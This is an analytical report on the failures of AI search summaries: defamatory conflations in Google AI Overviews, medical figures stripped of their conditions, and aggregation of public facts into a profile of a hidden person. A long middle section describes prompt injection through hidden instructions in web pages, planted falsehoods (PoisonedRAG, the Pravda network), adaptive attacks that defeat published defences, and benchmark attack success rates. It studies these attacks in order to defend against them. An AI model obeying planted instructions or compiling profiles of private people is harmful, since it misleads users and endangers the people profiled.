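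Google denied the allegations in court. It said publicly that most Overviews are accurate, that "mistakes can happen" with new technology, and that it had acted quickly to fix the problem (Landymore, *Solar Company Sues Google for Giving Damaging Information in AI Overviews*). But PPC Land found that one search still produced the false claim on November 11, 2025.

Google had moved the case from state to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on January 9, 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains. The ruling was procedural and left the question of liability to the Minnesota state court.

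### Two men with one surname

Ashley MacIsaac is a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after people there saw an AI Overview about him. According to the claim he filed in Ontario in February 2026, the Overview falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly. CKOM reports that MacIsaac told interviewers the accusations came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

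MacIsaac sought $1.5 million. At the time of the cancellation, Google said that the Overview no longer made the connection, and that it uses cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve them. MacIsaac ended the suit on July 29, 2026, according to Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. The notice gave no reason, and no court tested his claims.

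As a side effect of the correction, by May 2026 a search for the other man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to MacIsaac, as National Post found in *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). The warning was true and fair, but it still put his name in front of people reading about sexual offences.

A similar mix-up may be behind a lawsuit in Illinois. James Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that an Overview described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such statement (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). In the series, Keene tries to get a confession from another prisoner, who was serving life, so the model may have confused the two men. Keene has not proved his allegations. The Munich judgment against Google also concerned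 a conflation, in which Overviews falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

### Which checks could have caught the mix-ups

Better sources would not have helped Wolf River. An attorney general's announcement is about the best source on whom the office has sued, and any reviewer would have approved it. The answer looked like an ordinary report of a consumer-protection case, so a safety classifier given only that text would probably not have flagged it. A checker with outside knowledge might have found the official list of defendants, but it would still have had to infer from the absence of Wolf River's name that the claim was false.

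Comparing the answer with its cited pages would have been more direct. If the complaint describes those pages correctly, none of them supported the central claim, and a good support checker should have flagged that claim.

MacIsaac's case is harder, because the articles apparently did describe the convictions of a man called MacIsaac. A checker that took each claim separately might find "MacIsaac was convicted of sexual assault" in a news report and accept it, just as Wikipedia seemed to support every claim about the two Dick Hanleys. It would have caught the error only by checking whether the convicted man was also the fiddler. Chiang and Lee's grouping method is designed to make this kind of check, but the articles would still need enough detail, such as a first name or an age, to tell the two men apart.

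A false claim produced by joining sources can also become a source itself. In February 2025, a Reddit user wrote that the Attorney General was suing Wolf River, and the company alleges that the user was relying on Google. If a later Overview had retrieved that post, a support check could have passed the same false claim it should have stopped the first time. A source check could then have caught the post, but only if it gave an anonymous post less weight than an official announcement.

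### Medical figures without their conditions

The Guardian began publishing an investigation of Google's health summaries in January 2026. In one case from The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), a summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, this was the opposite of the right advice and could have left patients less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Doctors advise many other people to eat less fat, so the model may have taken sound advice from a page meant for them. It may also have made the advice up, and the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

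The answers about liver tests are a clearer case of lost context. People who searched for the normal range got a mass of numbers that took no account of nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reports that experts were alarmed because these answers could mislead people with serious liver disease.

This can happen even when every number is correct. Suppose a hospital's page gives the upper limit for a liver enzyme as 33 units per litre for men and 25 for women, and the model writes, "The normal range goes up to 33." A woman whose result is 30 reads this and cancels her appointment, though her result is high by the hospital's own figures. A support checker that looks for 33 on the page will find it.

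Google's defence that high-quality websites supported many of the criticised answers doesn't address whether true sources can be joined into a damaging one. According to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*, Google would not comment on individual removals, but a spokesperson said the company works on broad improvements when Overviews "miss some context". Missing context describes the problem better than the quality of the websites does.

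Gizmodo tried the two searches for which Google had removed the Overviews and found short excerpts from ordinary results at the top of the page instead. Excerpts can lose context too. One Google snippet ran the end of an unrelated child-indecency case into the name of a man called Colin O'Kroley. But an excerpt at least looks like part of something longer. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, slightly different wordings of the same questions could still produce an Overview, so users could easily get around the removals by accident.

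As with the 40 mg dose, a reviewer would approve the source, and a classifier would struggle to tell the bad answer from good ones. A more knowledgeable checker could do better. Normal ranges are known to vary, so an answer that mentions neither sex nor age looks incomplete even without the source.

Comparing the claim with the page can catch the error if the checker first writes out what the claim implies. A reader will take "the normal range goes up to 33" to mean "the normal range goes up to 33 for everyone", and the page contradicts that. *Molecular Facts* takes a similar approach, but here the missing detail is the group of people the number applies to.

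Harmful omissions are hard to check for because every summary leaves things out. The hospital's page may also mention pregnancy, recent exercise, common medicines and the laboratory's equipment. A checker can't require all of these without making the summary nearly as long as the page, but if it required none, it would pass the answer about 33. Deciding which omissions could change what a reader does takes medical judgement as well as a comparison of the two texts.

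### Facts that do little harm apart

An answer can be dangerous because it is true, unlike those in the cases so far, which left the reader believing something false or incomplete. Suppose a woman has moved to a new town to escape a violent former partner. A dental practice lists her among its staff, a school newsletter thanks her for running the cake stall, and a choir's website shows her in the front row. The former partner asks an assistant where she is now, and it tells him where she works, which school her child attends and where she sings.

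All three claims are true, and a retrieved page supports each one. By the scoring method in *Ragas*, the answer gets 3 / 3, or 1.0. If the model adds a fourth supported fact, such as the evening on which the choir rehearses, the answer becomes more dangerous but still scores 1.0. The score is always 1.0 when every claim has support, however much the answer reveals. Fixing the conflation and lost-context problems would make no difference, because the answer doesn't confuse this woman with anyone else or drop a condition.

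The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 1989, in *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI compiled such records, known as rap sheets, from police forces across the country. The journalists argued that Medico had no privacy interest in arrests and convictions that were already on public record somewhere.

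The Court disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote its opinion, saw a vast difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He said the scattered records had "practical obscurity". In theory anyone could see them, but the work of finding them gave the people they described some protection, and releasing the FBI's summary would have removed that protection.

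The decision applies to government files requested under the Freedom of Information Act, so it doesn't restrict what a search company may summarise. Still, a system that can search many websites and write up the results in a few seconds reduces practical obscurity much as the FBI's summary would have, and it is available to far more people.

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove named this kind of harm "aggregation", which he defines as gathering information about a person. One fact may tell a stranger little, but several facts combined can reveal things the person never expected anyone to know. Solove thinks this can be harmful even when each fact was already available, because people decide what to disclose partly on the assumption that nobody will put it all together. He also warns that a profile can give a distorted picture, since it may include a lot about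 someone's debts and nothing about why he got into them.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum instead argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can be wrong even when the information is not secret. The school thanked the woman in a newsletter meant for other parents. On this view, the assistant does something wrong by passing even that one fact to the man she fled from. Solove's account better explains why revealing three facts is worse than revealing one.

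People have good reasons to collect facts about each other. Tenants look up landlords, voters look up candidates, and journalists investigate companies. The reporters who lost the Supreme Court case were looking into possible corruption. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to a general rule for rap sheets, citing the example of a congressional candidate recently convicted of tax fraud. An assistant that refused to combine public facts about anyone would protect that candidate as well as the woman in hiding.

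### The mosaic argument and its critics

Governments have used a similar argument, called the mosaic argument, to keep secrets. It holds that an agency may withhold a harmless-looking fact because an adversary could combine it with others to learn something important. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted reasoning of this kind when it allowed the CIA to withhold the names of researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, its programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The Court reasoned that a small detail can help a foreign intelligence service even when its importance is not obvious in isolation.

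The argument is plausible, since intelligence services do work like this, but it seems to have no limit. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government used it to close the immigration hearings of people it considered of special interest, arguing that even their names might help terrorists. In 2002, one federal appeals court accepted this reasoning and another rejected it, in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because the government could use it to close any hearing.

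David Pozen makes the fullest version of this criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepts that adversaries can piece information together, but argues that agencies can use the theory to justify withholding almost anything, because judges can't easily test a prediction about what an unknown adversary might do with a fact. He argues that courts had become too willing to take such predictions on trust.

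A related dispute is over how much information is too much. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to track a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, though anyone could have seen each journey from the street. Orin Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), objected that courts would then have to decide how long tracking must last before it requires a warrant, which methods of surveillance count, and whether to add them together. The Supreme Court later decided the case on a narrower ground. Kerr's questions also apply to an assistant. If three facts about the woman are too many, it isn't obvious whether two would be acceptable.

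These criticisms are strongest against filtering passages. Blocking the school newsletter because somebody might combine it with the dental practice's staff page would rest on the same speculation as the government's judgement, and the same reasoning could justify blocking nearly every page that mentions a person. It would also prevent the assistant from answering harmless questions, such as when the school fair takes place.

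Checking a finished answer takes much less guesswork than reviewing a document before release. An agency releasing a document has to imagine what other people might add to it, but an assistant has already combined its sources, so the combination can be checked before the user sees it. The check can detect that the answer gives a private person's workplace, her child's school and her weekly movements, and it may also be able to detect that the question was about finding her.

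Existing classifiers may not catch it, though. Llama Guard 4's privacy category covers only sensitive personal information that is not public, and everything in the answer about the woman is public. An operator could write a broader policy for a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but would then have to decide what to do about landlords and candidates. The assistant usually can't tell a violent former partner from an old friend who has lost touch.

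A user can also spread the work over several questions. If the man asks on Monday where she works and on Thursday which choirs in the town have a website, neither answer contains the whole profile. A check on the conversation might still detect the pattern, but not if he used another account or another company's assistant for the second question. The operator, like the agency, would then have to guess what someone might do with a harmless fact.

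Recent research suggests that language models have made such profiles much easier to compile. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models with web access could accurately collect personal information about real people, and that developers' safeguards did not reliably prevent it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) found that models could often identify the person behind a pseudonymous account from what they had written, in cases where older automated methods rarely succeeded.

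Neither finding shows how often ordinary assistants expose people by accident, since both groups tested deliberate misuse. Matching accounts to people also raises the problem of conflation again. If a system attributes a stranger's posts about his drug use to a teacher with similar interests, the profile is false even though every post is real. A support check could help by showing that no source connects the teacher with the account. But if the match is right and a source confirms it, the check will pass the profile.

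## Whether planted documents can be recognised before they steer an answer

Some people write pages to mislead language models, although nobody wrote the pages about Wolf River or Ashley MacIsaac for that purpose. Someone who wants to mislead a model can do it in two ways. A weedkiller seller could hide instructions in a page on lawn care, telling any model that reads it to recommend the seller's product. The seller could also publish an ordinary-looking page that falsely claims a rival's product turns lawns yellow.

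A check is much more likely to catch the hidden instruction than the false claim about yellow lawns. There is no honest reason for a page about lawns to include orders to a language model, so a system can look for such text or prevent it from triggering anything. The claim is harder to spot because honest gardeners post similar complaints all the time, and some of them are right. Recognising the false one requires information about who wrote the page or evidence from other sources.

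Neither problem got much attention in early research on retrieval. Brown and colleagues reviewed 128 highly cited RAG studies published between 2020 and May 2025 and classed only five (3.91%) as mainly about security.

### From Bing Chat to official warnings

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on applications they had built for the purpose.

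The UK's National Cyber Security Centre at first suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025 it was more pessimistic, because a language model does not separate commands from data the way a database does. A developer can label a retrieved passage as data, but the label is just more text, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

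David C proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this weakness, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage, and to consider not using a language model for the task if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

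The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." ITPro reports that OpenAI found the same year, through its own testing of its AI browser, Atlas, that prompt injection was a long-term security problem. OpenAI responded with a model trained against attacks and a faster process for finding and fixing flaws. Analysts at Gartner had warned companies to ban AI browsers.

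### What the published success rates count

Developers now publish figures for how often hidden instructions succeed, and these vary widely, mainly with what the model is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

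If every attempt had the same independent chance a of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − a)^k.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 98% after 20 attempts. The actual figure was still below 80% after 200, so some attacks must have failed consistently while others succeeded quickly. An average single-attempt rate can therefore hide a few situations in which the model is very easy to mislead.

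The most useful comparison between developers comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. It worked with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers to build a benchmark from attacks that had succeeded in those competitions. It chose attacks that tended to work on more than one model, so they are harder to resist than a typical planted page.

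According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a single attack on this benchmark succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

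Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI submitted a version with safeguards switched on, while Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, so the real gap between the two companies may be wider.

OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by the company's own automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Part of the difference between this 0.21% failure rate and the 8.5% comes from the number of attempts. A model that resists 99.79% of independent attempts would still fail at least once in 15 about 3.1% of the time. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. OpenAI trains its models against the same family of automated attackers, whereas the Gray Swan attacks come from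 people competing to find new ones.

A fixed set of known attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, so Anthropic uses attackers that adapt. In the coding tests of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's software practised on the test scenarios themselves and then made 200 attempts at each. The browser tests instead reused attacks developed against an older Claude model.

| Test | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success |
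|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40, falling to 18 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40, falling to 36 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14, unchanged |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110, falling to 0 |

The stronger coding attacker eventually succeeded in almost every scenario, even with safeguards. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because real attackers rarely know exactly where their text will end up, and repeated failures may expose them. That reasoning is fair for a company's private assistant but less reassuring for a public chatbot, because anyone can open an account and study it.

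Many of these failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over from Fable 5.1 when a safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Those may have been the milder attacks, since forceful ones are more likely to set off the classifier. Even so, the safeguard against hacking seems to have increased the risk from these attacks, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. It replaced Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

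Gray Swan's benchmark counts an attack as successful when the model does something harmful, such as sending out private data, deleting files or moving money. It doesn't count answers that recommend the wrong weedkiller. A model might resist a hidden instruction to empty a bank account but follow one to praise a product, because users legitimately ask for that too. The low attack success rates of late 2026 are good news for people who let assistants act for them, but weak evidence about whether hidden text can slant a written answer.

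### Denying authority to retrieved text

A simple defence is to mark retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft found that marking reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Marking is easy to add and needs few resources, so there is little reason to leave it out.

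But the attacks in that experiment had not adapted to the marking. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later tested twelve published defences, including marking, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Marking probably stops careless attackers and people reusing old tricks, who may be most attackers, but an operator cannot rely on it against someone determined.

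Detection means looking for the hidden instruction before the model acts on it. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on incoming content in many of its products. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut the rate of successful attacks by more than three quarters. David C warns against the crudest form of detection, a list of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

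Detectors also have to distinguish planted instructions from innocent ones. A pump manual includes instructions to switch off the power, a recipe consists mostly of instructions, and an article on computer security may even quote a real attack. Planted instructions are addressed to the model instead of the human reader, but whom an instruction addresses can be a matter of interpretation.

If planted instructions are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false, as with safety classifiers. A false alarm is less serious here than in a check on answers, because the system can usually drop the wrongly flagged passage and use the next one. It matters more when the dropped passage is the only one with the answer.

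An operator can limit what any retrieved text is able to trigger, instead of trying to recognise bad text. David C considers this the most important part of the design, and recommends ordinary software rules that the model cannot bypass. He endorses Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista's rule of thumb that a model reading something from an outsider should have only the powers one would give that outsider. For example, an assistant should not be able to delete files while it is reading emails from strangers. He also recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts can reveal them.

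*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach furthest with a system called CaMeL, which draws up a plan from the user's request alone, before the model reads any outside text. A second model, which cannot act, then extracts information from that text, and a program tracks where each piece of information may go. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It also used nearly three times as much text per task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

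A less drastic option is to have the assistant ask for approval. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office work made difficult by ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user first. The rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These were mostly honest mistakes rather than responses to planted text. The policy is also only another instruction that the model may disregard, so a rule in the payment software would be harder to get around.

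These limits do little for a system whose only action is to write an answer. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL can't prevent an attack that only makes an assistant summarise an email wrongly, because no forbidden action takes place. Attacks on search summaries are of this kind. Restricting what the model may do protects the user's files and money, but the seller can still get the answer they want about weedkiller.

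### False statements in ordinary prose

A model that ignored every hidden instruction could still repeat a planted falsehood. A check of whether the retrieved documents support the answer would pass it, just as it would pass advice to put salt on a lawn if one of those documents recommended it.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that a few planted texts could make a system give an attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time, even when its collection held millions of documents. A large collection offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages that rank highest for the question, so an attacker has to compete only with those.

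The same researchers tried to detect the planted texts by measuring how predictable their wording was to a language model, since garbled or machine-optimised text tends to score as unusual. But the planted texts' scores overlapped so much with those of honest texts that a threshold that caught most of them would also have removed many genuine passages. Better detectors may find subtler differences in style, but a carefully written lie need not have any.

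Planted documents have also steered answers outside the laboratory. In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain published invented claims about himself, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating them, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The claims were a harmless joke, and the test was easy because hardly anyone else had written on the subject. A false claim about aspirin would have had to compete with thousands of medical pages. But many questions that matter to somebody, such as whether a small turf supplier is honest, have almost no pages written about them.

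### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected large-scale attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed part of it in February 2024. The sites attract few human readers. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that they might be meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models. The non-profit called this tactic "LLM grooming".

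In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers. They linked to the network's own articles in 56 answers.

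In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much milder conclusion. They asked four chatbots about claims connected with the network and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to a Pravda site, and most of those warned that the source was unverified or disputed. The references tended to appear when a question was so narrow that reliable outlets had published little about it. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the results to these gaps in coverage, or "data voids", which Google also blamed for its advice on eating rocks.

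Much of the difference between 33% and 5% probably comes from the questions. Two thirds of NewsGuard's questions either assumed the falsehood or asked for help spreading it. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to what ordinary users see. NewsGuard also chose claims it already knew the network had promoted. Only 56 answers linked to the network, so many of the repeated claims may have come from elsewhere, such as other websites or the models' training. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is small, but its explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the volume of the network's material had broadly changed what the chatbots presented as true.

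The two explanations are compatible, though. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, intentionally or not, and a gap does no harm until somebody fills it with a falsehood. The explanations differ mainly in the remedies they suggest. If the network is the problem, an operator should block its sites, which is easy once someone has identified them but has to be repeated whenever new ones appear. If the gaps are the problem, blocking one network leaves them open to the next, and it would be better for reliable outlets to cover neglected subjects or for the assistant to say that it has found no good source.

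### Comparing independent sources

A system can also be protected by having it rely on more than one document. Suppose it checks a yes-or-no question against three independent sources, each of which is right 90% of the time, and goes with the majority. It will be right 97.2% of the time. If an attacker replaces one of the three with a planted document that is always wrong, both of the others have to be right, and accuracy falls to 81%. Adding more sources reduces the effect of a single planted document. With five sources, one of them planted, accuracy is 94.8%.

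Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this principle in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each passage separately, so a bad passage cannot affect how it reads the good ones, and the system then combines the answers. For some questions, they can prove that the final answer will stay correct whatever an attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a set number of the retrieved passages.

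With ten passages, the guarantee requires ten runs of the model, plus the work of combining the results. The method suits short factual questions better than those that need facts from two documents. If one page names the manufacturer of a pump and another gives that manufacturer's recall notice, no single run will connect them. The proof does not cover an attacker who supplies most of the passages.

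The arithmetic holds only if the sources are independent. A hundred and fifty websites that republish the same false article are one source, and counting them separately would make the falsehood look well established. Honest repetition causes the same problem, as when newspapers print the same agency report. A checker can group pages with nearly identical wording, but it is much harder to detect that two differently worded articles rest on the same press release.

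Comparison also works against true statements that only one source has made. A local newspaper may be the only outlet to report that a councillor took a bribe, and a company's notice may be the first warning of a faulty pump. A system that required confirmation would withhold both until another source repeated them. It could instead tell the reader that one newspaper has reported the claim and no other source confirms it. That would also be an honest way to handle the complaint about yellow lawns, although many readers would probably still avoid the product.

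When other sources are missing, the remaining safeguard is knowing who wrote the document. A hospital assistant that retrieves only protocols approved by named pharmacists doesn't need to detect from the wording whether a stranger wrote one. This protection depends on controlling who can add or change files. Many companies connect their assistants to shared drives that hundreds of employees and contractors can edit, and to emails and customer tickets that anyone can send. Although these collections are private, so many people can add to them that they are closer to the open web than to the hospital's protocols.

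## How often answers fail, and whether the source or the writing is at fault

An audit can show whether bad sources or bad writing cause most wrong answers only if it checks both whether each answer is true and whether its source supports it. Most audits check only one. Checking support alone can find only faults in the writing, while checking accuracy alone counts the errors without showing where they came from.

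### Simple questions put to Google

The best-known audit to measure both covers Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran it at the request of The New York Times. The audit used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI wrote to test language models. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had upgraded Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

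GPT-5 judged whether each Overview matched the known answer, and HallOumi++, Oumi's own support-checking model, judged whether the passages that the Overview linked to supported each sentence. In February, 91% of the Overviews were correct, but 56% of the correct ones contained something that the linked passages did not support. Of all the February answers, about 40% (0.91 × 0.44) were therefore correct and fully supported, about 51% (0.91 × 0.56) were correct but not fully supported, and 9% were wrong. In October, 85% were correct, and 37% of the correct ones were not fully supported.

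| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links support every claim | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the links do not support every claim | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Overviews therefore became more accurate and harder to verify at the same time.

Bad sources could account for at most 9% of the February answers, the share that were wrong. Oumi did not divide those errors by cause, and the newspaper's examples include errors from both sources and writing. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of its three links was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an Overview linked to the organisation's site, which listed him, but said there was no record of his induction. Better sources might have prevented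 the first error but not the second. Wrong Overviews cited Facebook slightly more often than correct ones (7% against 5%), which is weak evidence that poor sources caused many of the errors.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". It prefers a smaller version of the test that its own staff have checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions, so mistakes in the answer key probably matter little. The objection about what people search for is stronger, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard and Oumi kept only the Overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages that Oumi could find. So the audit is a better guide to obscure facts than to everyday searches.

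### Why an unsupported claim may not be an invention

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but judged support on every claim in the Overview. An Overview that gave the right year for the Marley museum and added one unsupported remark about its garden would count toward the 51%, so that figure shouldn't be read as the share of answers in which the model made something up.

Oumi also had to assume that Google gave the model only the linked passages, along with their page titles and addresses. Google may have given it more of each page, or other pages that the Overview did not cite. An answer may also have come from the model's training. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search, so it could probably have answered many of these questions without the pages.

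The checker can be wrong too. Oumi reviewed its checker's verdicts by hand on 25 accurate Overviews and found few mistakes, but the sample was small.

The audit of trending searches by Xu and colleagues shows other ways a claim can appear unsupported when neither the source nor the writing is at fault. Only 48% of claims in their climate category had support, mainly because many of those searches were about the weather. Google seems to have taken the temperatures from live data, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers read them. The researchers also could not read most social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the overall share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

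An unsupported number may still be real. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 unsupported numbers in its hand-checked samples. In 47 cases, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. These errors are still faults in the writing, but they resemble conflation more than invention. Search summaries may differ, since they draw on other people's pages instead of the agent's own results.

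### How the claims failed

Xu and colleagues sorted the unsupported claims they found into three types. Of all claims, 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. The contradicted claims are the clearest evidence that the writing is at fault. In one, an Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. When the cited pages disagree, the sources are partly at fault. For example, two pages gave different release years for the same film, and the Overview picked one.

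The audit did not test whether the supported claims were true, so it cannot show that bad writing causes more errors than bad sources.

Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, which looks much better than Oumi's 67%. They used easier questions, a different judge and the full text of each page, all of which may have raised their figure. But the two audits had similar results for whole answers. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, while 40% of the answers in Oumi's test were both correct and fully supported. The Overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low failure rate per claim affects many answers. If the failures were independent, only about 22% of these Overviews would have had full support. The actual figure is higher because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers.

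### What journalists found in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. An answer could have problems in more than one category.

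| Category | Examples of problems | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The cited page does not support the claim, or there is no source | 31% |
| Accuracy | Wrong facts, altered or invented quotations | 20% |
| Context | Missing facts or viewpoints that leave the reader misled | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | An opinion presented as a fact, or credited to the wrong person | 6% |

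The journalists also looked for opinions that the assistant had added and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

The 31% for sourcing mostly measures how well the assistants cited their sources, not how good the sources were. Gemini raised the figure considerably, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. The study's design may have contributed, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster and then linking to a different source.

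The accuracy category combines errors caused by bad sources with errors caused by bad writing. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. An operator could have prevented Copilot's mistake by excluding old articles, but not Gemini's, because its source was current and correct. The EBU reports that both kinds of error occurred but does not count each kind. Some errors were apparent without checking a source, as when Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

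Quotations are easier to classify because the journalists compared them with the cited page. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's wording or attribution.

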